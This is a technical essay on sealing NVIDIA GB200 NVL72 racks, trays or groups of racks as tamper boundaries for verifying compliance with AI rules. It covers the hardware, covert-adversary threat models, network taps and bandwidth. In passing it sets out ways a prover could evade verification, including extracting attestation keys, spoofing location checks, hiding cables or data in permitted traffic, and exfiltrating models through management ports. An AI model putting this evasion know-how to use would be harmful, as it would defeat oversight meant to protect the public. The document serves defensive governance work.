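# Sealing a whole AI rack: whether systems such as the GB200 NVL72 make a good tamper boundary

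## The NVL72 rack and the idea of a tamper boundary

The GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized computer that NVIDIA designs and sells. It links 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, closely enough to work together on one large model. A tamper boundary is a closed surface around hardware. The people relying on it trust that nobody has altered anything inside, and they expect to notice any entry. Researchers who study how to check compliance with AI rules have considered putting such a boundary around the whole cabinet, which may make sense if the cabinet already works as a self-contained unit.

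In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest a version of this proposal that encloses "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together on one task. They give NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack as an example of hardware that may set the size of a pod. Recording everything that the chips in a pod send one another would be impractical, so they would record what enters and leaves the pod instead, which works only if both sides trust the pod's enclosure.

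### What is in the rack

*Hardware*, NVIDIA's guide to its own DGX-branded version of the NVL72, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray is a flat drawer about 4.4 centimetres high, with four GPUs, two CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run the operating system), and its own storage drives and network cards. The switch trays hold no GPUs and route traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest chip-to-chip network, which joins the 72 GPUs into one NVLink domain.

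Two ordinary Ethernet switches carry management traffic to and from a small controller in each tray, which lets an administrator supervise the tray separately from its main processors. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a bus bar, a thick metal conductor that serves every tray. Vertical pipes called manifolds supply coolant to the cold plates on the GPUs and CPUs, while fans cool the drives and network cards.

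The copper spine matters most here. When NVIDIA (2024) gave the rack's design to the Open Compute Project, a body that shares data-centre hardware designs, it described four vertical cartridges at the rear holding more than 5,000 copper cables. These cables connect every compute tray to the switch trays. The 2024 announcement calls the cables active, but the hardware guide describes the whole backplane as passive, meaning wire with no electronics along it.

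Far more data moves through the spine than leaves the rack. NVIDIA advertises NVLink as 36 times faster per GPU than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but that figure seems to count both directions of NVLink and only one of Ethernet. The like-for-like ratio is about 18, based on the switch trays' rated capacity. This gap is the main reason for thinking of the rack as a unit.

*Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk by an NVIDIA mechanical engineer, shows that the rack holds, from top to bottom, ten compute trays, nine switch trays and eight more compute trays, with power supplies above and below them. The cabinet is about 2.2 metres high, 0.6 metres wide and, with the extension frame, 1.2 metres deep.

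Network cables plug into the front of the compute trays, and technicians slide the trays in and out from that side. The rear gives access to the manifolds and their inlets and outlets, the cable cartridges and the bus bar. NVIDIA uses "blind-mate" connectors there, which align themselves as a tray slides in. Pulling a tray out from the front therefore disconnects its NVLink, power and coolant together, so a technician swapping a tray seldom needs to open the back.

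NVLink connections do not extend beyond the rack. NVIDIA's *data center architecture* guide describes one NVLink domain per rack and a separate scale-out network, usually optical fibre, that connects the racks. It also describes the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, as very similar, with the same 18 compute trays and nine switch trays.

Builds vary in smaller ways. Lenovo's *Rack front view* allows for six or eight power shelves in a GB300 rack. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical study of hardware that could enforce or prove compliance with AI rules, notes that Amazon fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems. An inspector would need the parts list for the particular rack, because the model name doesn't identify every component.

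### Provers, verifiers and covert adversaries

The prover runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims. The prover starts with a large advantage because it has the machine. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes an arrangement in which the customer owns and manages the racks, either in its own data centre or in rented space in a commercial one. The customer's staff can bring tools to the racks at any hour.

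Most proposals assume that the prover is a covert adversary, someone who will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost to the cheater of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, then deterrence holds when

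*p* × *C* > *G*.

An imperfect seal can still be useful. Suppose a prover would have to alter 50 racks for a violation to be worthwhile, and the verifier has only a 5% chance of noticing each alteration. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the verifier has about a 92% chance of noticing at least one.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. As Cankaya points out, an attacker can practice in secret on a replica and use only the methods that work reliably. A method that beats one seal may then beat all 50, so the important figure is the probability that such a method exists.

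The verifier may have bad intentions too. Cankaya assumes that in the worst case it wants to steal the prover's models, code and data, so the prover has reason to distrust any sensor the verifier installs. Seals are easier to accept, since Harack and colleagues think that most tamper-evidence measures would not affect the prover's own security.

Tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace of entry that an inspector or sensor can find. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that the inspector should be able to find the trace quickly and cheaply, and that such measures do not prevent entry. Tamper-responsive hardware acts automatically when it detects entry, for example by erasing cryptographic keys or disabling the chips.

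Petrie and Aarne match the two designs to claims about past and future use. Tamper evidence is enough for a claim about what the chips have already done, since a covert adversary does not want to leave any. A promise about future use needs a tamper response. Otherwise the owner can wait until they no longer want to keep the promise, remove the controls openly and keep the working chips. However, a false alarm may disable good hardware if the design responds to tampering, while a false alarm from a tamper-evident seal only requires an inspection.

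### What the verifier needs to believe

A verifier needs good reason to believe that it knows which chips are inside a governed rack, that nobody has altered them, and that data enters and leaves only over the monitored links.

Attestation is part of the answer to the first. It is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded. The chip signs with a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. If someone extracts the key, another device can sign in the chip's name without the verifier noticing. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim that its Confidential Computing feature, which relies on such keys, would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

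The verifier therefore wants a physical inventory as well as the signatures. The inventory has to show that the declared chips are present and that nothing else is. Harack and colleagues stress that the second is much harder to prove. It can mean searching everywhere an extra device might be, and such devices keep getting smaller.

The boundary can support the claim that the hardware is "unaltered" only in the sense that it is in the same state as when both parties last agreed to trust it. If a manufacturer or an intelligence service planted a flaw before the rack was closed, the seal will preserve it. No known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, and no known test can prove that two such chips are identical.

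How much one compromised chip matters depends on what the verifier fears, because a large forbidden training run would need many such chips, while a leak of secrets might need only one.

The belief about data depends on how the monitoring works. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network links copy the traffic and compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the content without revealing it. The prover stores the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks random samples, and the prover must produce data that match their hashes. An undeclared cable or a hidden radio would defeat this check without being detected, because every sampled record would still match its hash.

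Information can still leak through a sound tamper boundary in permitted traffic. Harack and colleagues warn that a prover could hide it there, for instance in the last digits of numbers that look like noise.

A sealed rack also cannot reveal anything about undeclared racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. Sealing helps with all of this except finding hidden data centres, which needs other means, such as intelligence work and whistleblowers.

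### Three settings, three attackers

How strong the boundary must be depends on who would attack it, and that differs a good deal between a boundary used by a national regulator, one used by an export authority and one used by a pair of rival states.

| Setting | Prover | Verifier | Attacker's resources | Attacker's access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic regulation | An AI company | Its own government | A small circle of trusted staff | Its own data centre, or remote use through a cloud provider |
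| Export control | A foreign buyer | The exporting government | Anything from a smuggler to a state laboratory | Private and unlimited once the hardware is diverted |
| Treaty between rivals | A state and its companies | Another state | Hundreds of specialists, possibly a hand in the design | Continuous, on its own territory |

Under domestic regulation, the government can enforce the law against the company. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to limit the secret to a few employees, since any of them might become a whistleblower, and to alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed. They think the chips' existing security features may be enough in this case, without much added physical protection.

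Export control has a different problem, which is that chips can be diverted. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to a number of countries, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion. One remedy they discuss is a location check. A server sends the chip a challenge and the chip signs a reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. An attacker could defeat this check by extracting the chip's key and loading it onto a device in a permitted country, which would then answer in the chip's place.

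A tamper-evident seal is of little use once a rack has reached a warehouse that no inspector knows about, because nobody will check it. Only a tamper response that works without an inspector would still matter. The thief has plenty of time and, if the diversion is already known, little reason to be discreet. The necessary skills also exist at industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

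A treaty between rivals, the case Cankaya has in mind, is the hardest of these. The prover is then a government working with all its domestic companies, and it has some of the best offensive capabilities in the world. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a covert operation could involve hundreds of people. They also raise the possibility that a state that helps design the enclosure will leave a weakness in it, such as a spot that a particular kind of laser attack can get through.

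While the treaty lasts, a cheating state wants to avoid detection, so random inspections and foreign intelligence services limit what it can risk. If it openly leaves the treaty, these limits no longer apply. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts then looking for a flaw they could exploit on every device the state owns.

They judge that states can probably defeat the best secure enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Cankaya is no more hopeful about seals alone and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the hardware for as long as it is in use. For a treaty, then, a sealed rack makes sense as one layer of protection inside a guarded building, but it shouldn't be the only protection while the prover has the hardware.

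### Where the surface could go

Petrie and Aarne list possible enclosures from a single chip to an entire data centre. The smallest on an NVL72 is the chip package, which contains one GPU and the memory stacked beside it. A boundary around a board would enclose two GPUs, a CPU and the wiring between them. Each compute tray has two such boards, and a boundary around the tray would be its metal case, which also holds the drives, network cards and management controller.

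A boundary at the rack would surround all the trays and the copper spine, so NVLink traffic would never cross it. A boundary around a group of racks, such as the eight that NVIDIA lists for a DGX SuperPOD, could also enclose the scale-out cables between them. The largest boundary would be the walls, floor, ceiling and doors of the data hall, and everyone who works on the machines would pass through it.

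## Deciding whether to seal a tray, a rack or a group of racks

Published proposals put the tamper boundary everywhere from a single chip to a whole data centre, partly because they address different problems. A verifier that wants to record the data crossing the boundary needs little data to cross it, which favours a large enclosure. A small enclosure is better if the verifier is worried about break-ins, because each break-in exposes fewer GPUs.

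### Fitting the boundary to the work

Harack and colleagues favour pods because AI companies already organise their work around them. One chip usually does only a fragment of a job, but a pod has enough chips to do a whole one, such as answering a customer's request with a large model. A verifier can therefore ask whether the pod did what its owner declared, and a gateway machine at the edge of the pod could record the evidence.

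This argument is strong for inference, which means running a finished model. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that one rack-scale machine has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. The answers also take up very little bandwidth. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that sending each token (a word or piece of a word) to the customer takes about 200 bytes, including packaging. If every GPU produced 3,000 tokens a second, a rack would send out about 0.35 gigabits per second, less than a millionth of its NVLink capacity.

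Operators often split inference between machines that read the prompt and machines that write the answer, and the two sets exchange large files of intermediate results. MIRI therefore takes a pair of pods as the smallest self-contained unit, although it thinks an operator could make the unit smaller. If each rack had its own boundary, the operator would have to keep both stages in the same rack or let the verifier record the traffic between racks.

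The argument is much weaker for training. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, which would fill about 222 racks of 72. The GPUs in such a run keep exchanging updates to the model, so heavy traffic would cross the wall of every rack. Harack and colleagues suggest pods for checking training steps too, but each pod could account only for its own share of a step. Cankaya accepts a boundary around a few hundred chips for inference, but for training he wants either a boundary around the whole cluster or devices that sample traffic on the fast networks inside it.

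These authors also use "pod" for very different amounts of hardware. Harack and colleagues give an example with 72 GPUs, Cankaya has a few hundred chips in mind, and Cankaya and colleagues mention pods with thousands of Google's TPUs. So wanting to seal the unit of work doesn't settle whether to seal one rack or eight.

### What a larger enclosure gains and loses

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. An enclosure could follow the dimensions of MGX, the open rack standard that the NVL72 uses. New security hardware inside the chip would take far longer. They guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, bringing the total to between 3.7 and 7.9 years. GB200 racks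 already running would never get the new hardware.

They also give three reasons against a large enclosure: one breach exposes many GPUs, a larger surface has more room for flaws, and something inside is more likely to fail, which matters because a secure enclosure should ideally never be opened.

A smaller enclosure has less surface, but sealing a whole cluster in small enclosures creates more surface in total. A compute tray half a metre wide and 0.8 metres deep would have about 0.9 square metres of outer surface, or 0.23 per GPU. An NVL72 cabinet has about 9.4 square metres, or 0.13 per GPU. For an enclosure around eight racks, MIRI allows for 68 square metres of panels, or 0.12 per GPU. Larger enclosures therefore reduce the total area to inspect, but each one gives an attacker more surface to search for a flaw that would expose everything inside.

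Small enclosures have advantages against a skilled attacker. According to Petrie and Aarne, tampering with logic on the chip itself would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. A chip-sized enclosure can also be fitted early in the supply chain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one chip per enclosure by default, with several chips as the alternative. The design adds a second processor inside the enclosure to encrypt and sign everything that leaves it.

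The GB200 lacks that second processor, so a seal around the GPU package alone would enclose too little. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Blackwell GPUs, including those in the GB200, depend on a secure area in the CPU to isolate their memory and check their code. If the seal left out the CPU, an attacker could tamper with the CPU instead. The smallest sensible boundary on this hardware is therefore the board, which has two GPUs and their CPU, or the tray.

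Sealing only the compute trays leaves their NVLink traffic exposed. GPUs reach one another through the switch trays, so even two GPUs in the same compute tray exchange NVLink traffic over the copper spine, outside the tray's seal, where a prover could try to attach an undeclared machine. Encrypting the links would remove much of this problem, and VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts its entire NVLink fabric. On a GB200, the verifier would have to protect the compute trays, the switch trays and the spine between them, which is simpler to do with a single enclosure around the rack.

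### Why eight racks, and what finer divisions cost

MIRI's example encloses eight racks because NVIDIA sells its DGX systems in blocks of that size. The enclosure is sheet metal on at least five sides, with doors for maintenance. It is mainly meant to stop hidden signals from bypassing the recorded links, and the design relies on guards and inspections to deal with people who open the doors.

The post proposes limiting covert communication to a few kilobits per second. Doing this with shielding, radio jamming and power-line filters is much cheaper than blocking every signal. At five kilobits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

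MIRI puts the parts for each group at roughly $35,000 to $150,000. The eight racks in a group cost $32 million at $4 million each, so the parts come to about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware cost. Guards and inspections are extra, and MIRI describes its estimate as a work in progress.

Smaller boundaries would reduce the number of GPUs that can communicate without being recorded, but they would cost more. The post doesn't include a price for a boundary around each rack, but its figures allow a rough upper limit. If every rack needed the full set of parts that eight racks now share, the boundaries would cost between 0.9% and 3.8% of the price of the hardware.

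The real figure is probably lower. MIRI expects power filters to be one of the largest costs, and the 64 power cables it counts for a group of eight racks need filters however the racks are divided. The raw steel for the whole eight-rack skin costs less than $450, so metal would add little. The added expense would come mainly from fabrication, more sensors and jammers, and equipment for network links that would otherwise stay inside the group.

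Cankaya thinks that to be politically and commercially acceptable, the whole retrofit must cost less than 10% of what the hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% if regulation required it. The eight-rack design easily meets these limits. Single-rack boundaries probably meet the looser ones, unless the racks are used for training and need expensive recording equipment on every fast link.

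Sealing racks in groups also saves floor space. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between pods and other hardware to make eavesdropping and hidden signalling harder. A single line of 1,389 racks, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would be about 830 metres long with no gaps, about 990 metres with a 0.9-metre gap after every eighth rack and about 2,080 metres with the same gap after every rack. Putting sheet metal between the racks instead, as MIRI's design does, would save most of the space taken up by the gaps.

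Thiergart and colleagues ask for much stronger walls around individual racks that process the most sensitive models. They require shielded cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold drop in power, along with tamper protection on the GPUs and a secured building. They want to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing models, so the company running the racks is on the defender's side. A treaty verifier has to allow for that company cheating, but can tolerate slow leaks. MIRI considers such shielding difficult for AI racks because so much air, power and fibre has to pass through the walls.

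### Relying on the building

A verifier could also leave the racks unsealed and watch the building instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible in under two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* combines tamper-evident cameras and access controls with attestation across the whole site.

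Cankaya and colleagues likewise record traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, and they want the method to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more. The recording is meant to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving unnoticed, though they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the job from running.

Boundaries around racks or small groups of racks can limit the size of a training job. According to figures from Petrie and Aarne, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in 56 days, or about 115,000 GPU-days. At the same speed per GPU, one 72-GPU rack would need about 4.4 years for the same job, and a group of eight racks would need 199 days. If newer GPUs were three times as fast, these times would be about 18 months and 66 days. A hall of 100,000 GPUs with nothing recorded inside could do the job in about a day even at the old speed, if the work divided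 perfectly.

This comparison makes the eight-rack group look less safe than its low cost suggests. A prover with 66 undisturbed days could train a substantial model inside one. Leaking a model the size of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 34 years at one byte per parameter and five kilobits per second. But the prover might not need to export the model if it could run the model inside the same enclosure and send out short answers.

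Inner boundaries also give the verifier a second set of records. Harack and colleagues describe nested networks in which data passes one recorder at the edge of the pod and another at the edge of the building. A prover would have to defeat both to send data out unseen.

Cankaya argues that a treaty needs a guarded building whether the parties seal trays, racks or groups of racks. If so, it makes little sense to pay for an extremely strong rack enclosure, because the rack's wall mainly has to slow an intruder down, show evidence of tampering and keep unrecorded traffic inside a small group of GPUs.

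### The same choice for 100,000 GPUs

These differences grow quickly at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* gives the NVLink capacity inside a rack as 130 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The same figure also applies to the GB200.

| Sealed unit | Number of seals | GPUs exposed by one breach | Traffic left unmonitored inside each unit |
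| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip package | 100,000 | 1 | Between the GPU and its own memory |
| Compute tray | 25,000, plus about 12,500 for switch trays | 4 | Between the tray's GPUs and CPUs, but no NVLink traffic between GPUs |
| Rack | About 1,389 | 72 | All NVLink traffic, up to 130 terabytes per second |
| Group of eight racks | About 174 | 576 | NVLink traffic up to 1,040 terabytes per second, plus the network between the eight racks |
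| Data hall | 1 | Up to 100,000 | Everything except traffic to and from the outside |

The tray seals would still leave the copper spines uncovered. Each rack has more than 5,000 cables in its spine, so someone would have to protect or inspect about seven million cables in total by other means.

Whether 72 exposed GPUs are too many depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a violation needs 10,000 altered GPUs. The prover would have to breach 2,500 trays, 139 racks or 18 groups of eight racks. If the verifier had a 1% chance of noticing each breach, independently of the others, tray seals would let it catch the prover almost certainly. The chance would fall to 75% with rack seals and 17% with group seals.

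To match the rack seals, a seal around eight racks would therefore need to be about seven and a half times as likely to reveal each breach. That may be achievable, because a verifier with 174 enclosures can afford better sensors on each than one with 1,389, and can watch the doors more closely. Assuming independence also overstates the advantage of small units, since a method that defeats one tray seal may defeat all 2,500.

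Small units also make random inspections less disruptive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips at random by their unique identifiers and ask the operator for access. If a fraction *p* of the units has been altered and an inspection always finds the alteration, then the chance of finding at least one in *n* inspections is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

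The prover in this example has altered 10% of the GPUs. If it concentrates them in as few units as possible, about 10% of the units are altered, whatever their size. Inspecting about 29 units then gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Those 29 units contain 116 GPUs if they are trays and 2,088 if they are racks, so trays are much less work for an inspector who has to take the hardware apart.

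Stealing a model is different because one breach may be enough. Introl lists 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU for the GB300, so a tray of four GPUs holds about 1.15 terabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Sealing each tray instead of the rack would therefore not reliably prevent a thief from taking a whole model in one breach. The prover would need encryption or a tamper response that erases the keys.

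### Criteria for choosing

These comparisons suggest six questions to answer before choosing a unit.

1. Where will the hardware be? If it might end up somewhere that no inspector can visit, the protection has to stay attached to the chips and work by itself. This rules out an ordinary seal on a rack or building.

2. Can the declared work fit inside? The unit should be able to do its normal job while sending out no more data than the verifier can record. One rack is enough for much inference, and a split inference system may need several. Large training runs cross the boundary of any unit smaller than the cluster.

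3. What could the prover do inside without sending anything out? Divide the GPU-days that the forbidden job needs by the number of GPUs in the unit, and allow for their speed. If the unit could finish before the next inspection or memory wipe, it is too large for that schedule.

4. How many breaches does the violation take? If it takes hundreds, then modest seals may be enough, provided one hidden method can't beat them all. If it takes one, each seal has to be very strong or trigger a response.

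5. How often will someone have to open it? Larger units contain more parts that can fail, and a boundary that technicians cross every week gives the prover regular opportunities. The operator needs either spare capacity inside or a trusted way to supervise repairs.

6. Can the parties build it in time and afford it? A rack enclosure can fit existing machines. Protection inside the chip may take most of a decade to reach the whole fleet.

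When the answers conflict, it is fairest to start with the smallest unit that passes the second question on existing hardware. For a GB200 used for inference, that is usually the rack. The verifier should move up to eight racks only if the operator's normal traffic between racks is too heavy to record, or if separate walls cost too much. It would then need to inspect more often, because the larger group could finish a forbidden job sooner.

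### Which setting favours which unit

The rack is the better unit to seal for domestic regulation. The government can send inspectors and punish a company that blocks them, so tamper-evident seals are probably enough. Sealing whole racks also makes it harder for a company to hide altered hardware by reporting it lost. It might lose a few chips or even a tray, but it would have trouble explaining the loss of a two-metre cabinet with 72 GPUs. A regulator with a smaller budget could rely on the building's cameras and access records instead of rack seals.

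For export control, it is best to seal the smallest unit that can carry its own tamper protection. A smuggler can slide the trays out of a rack and leave the sealed cabinet behind, so the protection has to stay with the chips. Petrie and colleagues describe chips in tamper-responsive enclosures that run only if they can confirm that they are near a trusted landmark. The nearest equivalent for the GB200 would be a tamper-responsive enclosure around each tray, which would still have to be developed. Until then, rack seals can only help show that a shipment arrived intact and that the racks are still closed when an inspector visits.

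For a treaty between rivals, boundaries inside a guarded building are the better choice, and their size depends on the workload. For inference, the parties could use single racks, or groups of eight where the operator splits its work across racks. Cankaya expects the prover and verifier to negotiate the size. The prover will probably ask for larger groups, which interfere less with its network, and the verifier should ask for a shorter interval between inspections in return. For large training runs, the main boundary has to be the building or the whole cluster. Racks can still have seals to reveal physical tampering, but the verifier will learn little about the run from what it observes at the racks' edges unless it also samples the traffic between them.

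Military hardware may need another arrangement, because a state won't want its rival to know where the machines are. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing one or more pods in a standard shipping container, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility, and the owner could then move the container anywhere as long as its sensors kept reporting. However, the sensors might reveal the location, for example by picking up a tremor that the verifier set off on purpose, and any repair could mean bringing the whole container back for inspection.

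## Counting and handling the links that leave the rack

The rack makes a good boundary only if the verifier can account for every cable that passes through its wall. A fully cabled GB200 rack has well over a hundred external data cables. Its advantage is that these cables carry much less data than the copper spine inside the rack.

### What plugs into the rack

Each compute tray has four network cards with one 400-gigabit port each, according to NVIDIA's hardware guide. These cluster ports connect the GPUs to GPUs in other racks, and a rack has 72 of them, one per GPU. Each tray also has two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors, for storage and management traffic. Each of these cards has two ports, which makes 72 more ports per rack.

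There are nearly as many slow management ports. Each compute tray has three, one for its own management controller and two for the controllers on the BlueField cards, which makes 54 across the compute trays. According to NVIDIA's SuperPOD guide, each NVLink switch tray also has three, which adds 27. The controllers connect to two Ethernet switches inside the rack, so their cables don't need to cross the wall. But on the switch trays, two of the three ports serve the operating system instead of the controller, and an inspector should check where those cables go.

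The two Ethernet switches need uplinks to the rest of the building. Cisco (2026) runs them to a separate management switch in its design for the similar GB300 rack. Each NVLink switch also has a serial console, a text connection that a technician can use when the network is down.

| Link | Number per rack | Top speed in each direction | Does it cross the rack's wall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink over the copper spine | More than 5,000 cables | 64.8 terabytes per second in total | No |
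| Cluster ports | 72 | 3.6 terabytes per second in total | Yes |
| Storage and management ports on BlueField cards | 72 | Up to 3.6 terabytes per second in total | Yes |
| Slow management ports on compute trays | 54 | 1 gigabit per second each | No, they end at switches in the rack |
| Slow management ports on switch trays | 27 | Low | Only if someone routes them outside |
| Uplinks from the two Ethernet switches | At least 2 | Depends on the installation | Yes |
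| Serial consoles | At least 9 | 115,200 bits per second each by default | Only when someone plugs in |

At least 146 data cables therefore leave a fully connected rack. If the verifier sealed each tray instead, the same 144 fast network cables would cross the seals, along with the slow management cables and every NVLink connection in the spine. Sealing the rack keeps the spine inside the seal, but it doesn't reduce the number of cluster ports, because each GPU still has one.

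According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the external cables belong to three separate physical networks. One connects the GPUs across racks, another carries the slow management traffic, and the third carries both storage traffic and "in-band" management, which includes ordinary administration. A verifier can't tell from the position of a cable in the third network whether it is carrying an administrator's command or a copy of a model. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, therefore prefers separate wiring, because a physical wire's route is harder to fake than a packet's address.

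### Comparing the bandwidth

Each of the nine NVLink switch trays can carry 57.6 terabits per second in each direction. Together they can carry 518.4 terabits (64.8 terabytes) per second each way, or 129.6 terabytes per second counting both directions. The 72 cluster ports carry 28.8 terabits (3.6 terabytes) per second each way, or 7.2 terabytes per second counting both. Dividing 129.6 by 7.2 gives the ratio of 18 mentioned earlier.

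That ratio leaves out the BlueField ports. If all 72 can run at 400 gigabits at the same time, the rack's external capacity doubles and the ratio falls to nine. Nine is probably too pessimistic, because the two ports on a card may share some capacity, but it is the safer number for someone planning to monitor every link.

A tray would make a much worse boundary than the rack, because NVLink traffic would cross it. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink capacity, so 7.2 terabytes per second could cross the wall of a four-GPU tray. That equals the cluster traffic of the whole rack, and the verifier would have to handle 18 such trays.

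Low total bandwidth doesn't make an individual cable safe, though. DeepSeek's V3 model is 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a copy could leave through one 400-gigabit port in about 13 seconds, or through a one-gigabit management port in about an hour and a half. Even a serial console is roughly 20 times faster than the covert leak of five kilobits per second that MIRI's design tolerates.

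The management ports also give a lot of control. A technician who logs in to a server's management controller can get the equivalent of a local keyboard and screen, update firmware and control the power (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A verifier who monitored the fast fibres but ignored the slow copper cables would leave the prover a convenient way to move data in and out of the rack.

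### Unplugging what the work does not need

The easiest way to handle a link is to remove it. Inference needs so little external bandwidth that an operator could remove most of the rack's external links.

DeepSeek's published figures support the low estimate given earlier for a rack's output. Cankaya uses them to calculate that a group of 256 older H100-class GPUs would generate about 385,000 tokens per second and send out 0.77 gigabits per second. A 72-GPU share of that traffic would be about 0.22 gigabits per second.

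Even allowing for faster chips, MIRI expects only single-digit gigabits per second for a pod, apart from occasional file transfers. The largest of these transfers is loading a model. At 10 gigabits per second, the 671-gigabyte model would take nine minutes to load, which would be hardly noticeable once a week but a nuisance if the operator changed models often.

An inference rack could therefore leave all 72 cluster ports empty. Each compute tray would still need to receive requests and administrative commands, so the operator would probably put a small network switch inside the enclosure and bring out one or two uplinks. The slow management network could use a separate cable out of the enclosure. The enclosure wall makes the unused ports harder to exploit, because anyone who wanted to use one would have to get a cable through it.

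This works only if the whole inference job stays in the rack. If the operator processes prompts in one rack and generates answers in another, the intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, have to leave the rack. DeepSeek's eight-GPU servers each process about 73,700 prompt tokens per second, so 72 GPUs at that speed would process about 663,000. With a compact cache of 70 kilobytes per token, a rack that only processed prompts would send out about 46 gigabytes per second. That is nearly enough to fill a 400-gigabit link and more than a thousand times the traffic of the finished answers.

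One link of that size is still possible to monitor, but it is hard for the prover to store what it needs to answer the verifier's questions later. Storing every cache would take about four petabytes a day for a single rack. The prover could try to regenerate the data on demand instead, but a hash matches only if every bit does, and AI computations don't always repeat exactly.

Training is a harder exception because racks exchange updates. A rack's cluster ports could send one byte for each of V3's 671 billion parameters in about 0.19 seconds, while a single 10-gigabit uplink would take the same nine minutes as before. A hard bandwidth limit would therefore make ordinary multi-rack training impractically slow but barely affect inference.

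A bandwidth limit would not rule out unusual training methods. MIRI warns that a cheating prover could train over far slower links than normal if it accepted a moderately worse model for the same amount of computation. The limit is worth having because it costs almost nothing, but the verifier still needs to know what crosses the remaining links.

### Tapping fibre and copper

A network tap gives the verifier a copy of the traffic on a link. On optical fibre, it can be a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to the verifier's receiver. The splitter has no electronics, adds no delay and cannot change the data.

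The lost light matters, however, because modern optical links have little to spare. Cankaya expects even a 10% split to measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core and is normal on longer links, can usually tolerate a splitter, but multimode fibre, a cheaper type common on short links, mostly can't. Cankaya estimates that replacing the optics on one layer of the network would cost about 0.1% of the data centre's total cost if the buyer specified the change from the start, and about 1% as a retrofit.

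Copper links are much harder to tap. A fast electrical signal can lose all but about one part in 30,000 of its power in a copper channel, so a tap has to digitise the signal and reconstruct the data. One option is for the switch maker to build a copying function into its chips. The other is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and re-sends the signal, but this adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each hop, and the chip's maker would have to add an output for the verifier. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

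The best technical argument for sealing the whole rack is that it keeps the copper NVLink spine inside the boundary. If each tray were sealed separately, the verifier would have to either tap NVLink, which nobody can yet do without a chip maker's help, or leave it unmonitored. With a rack boundary, the verifier has only fibre and slow copper to monitor, at least until NVLink becomes optical and extends between racks.

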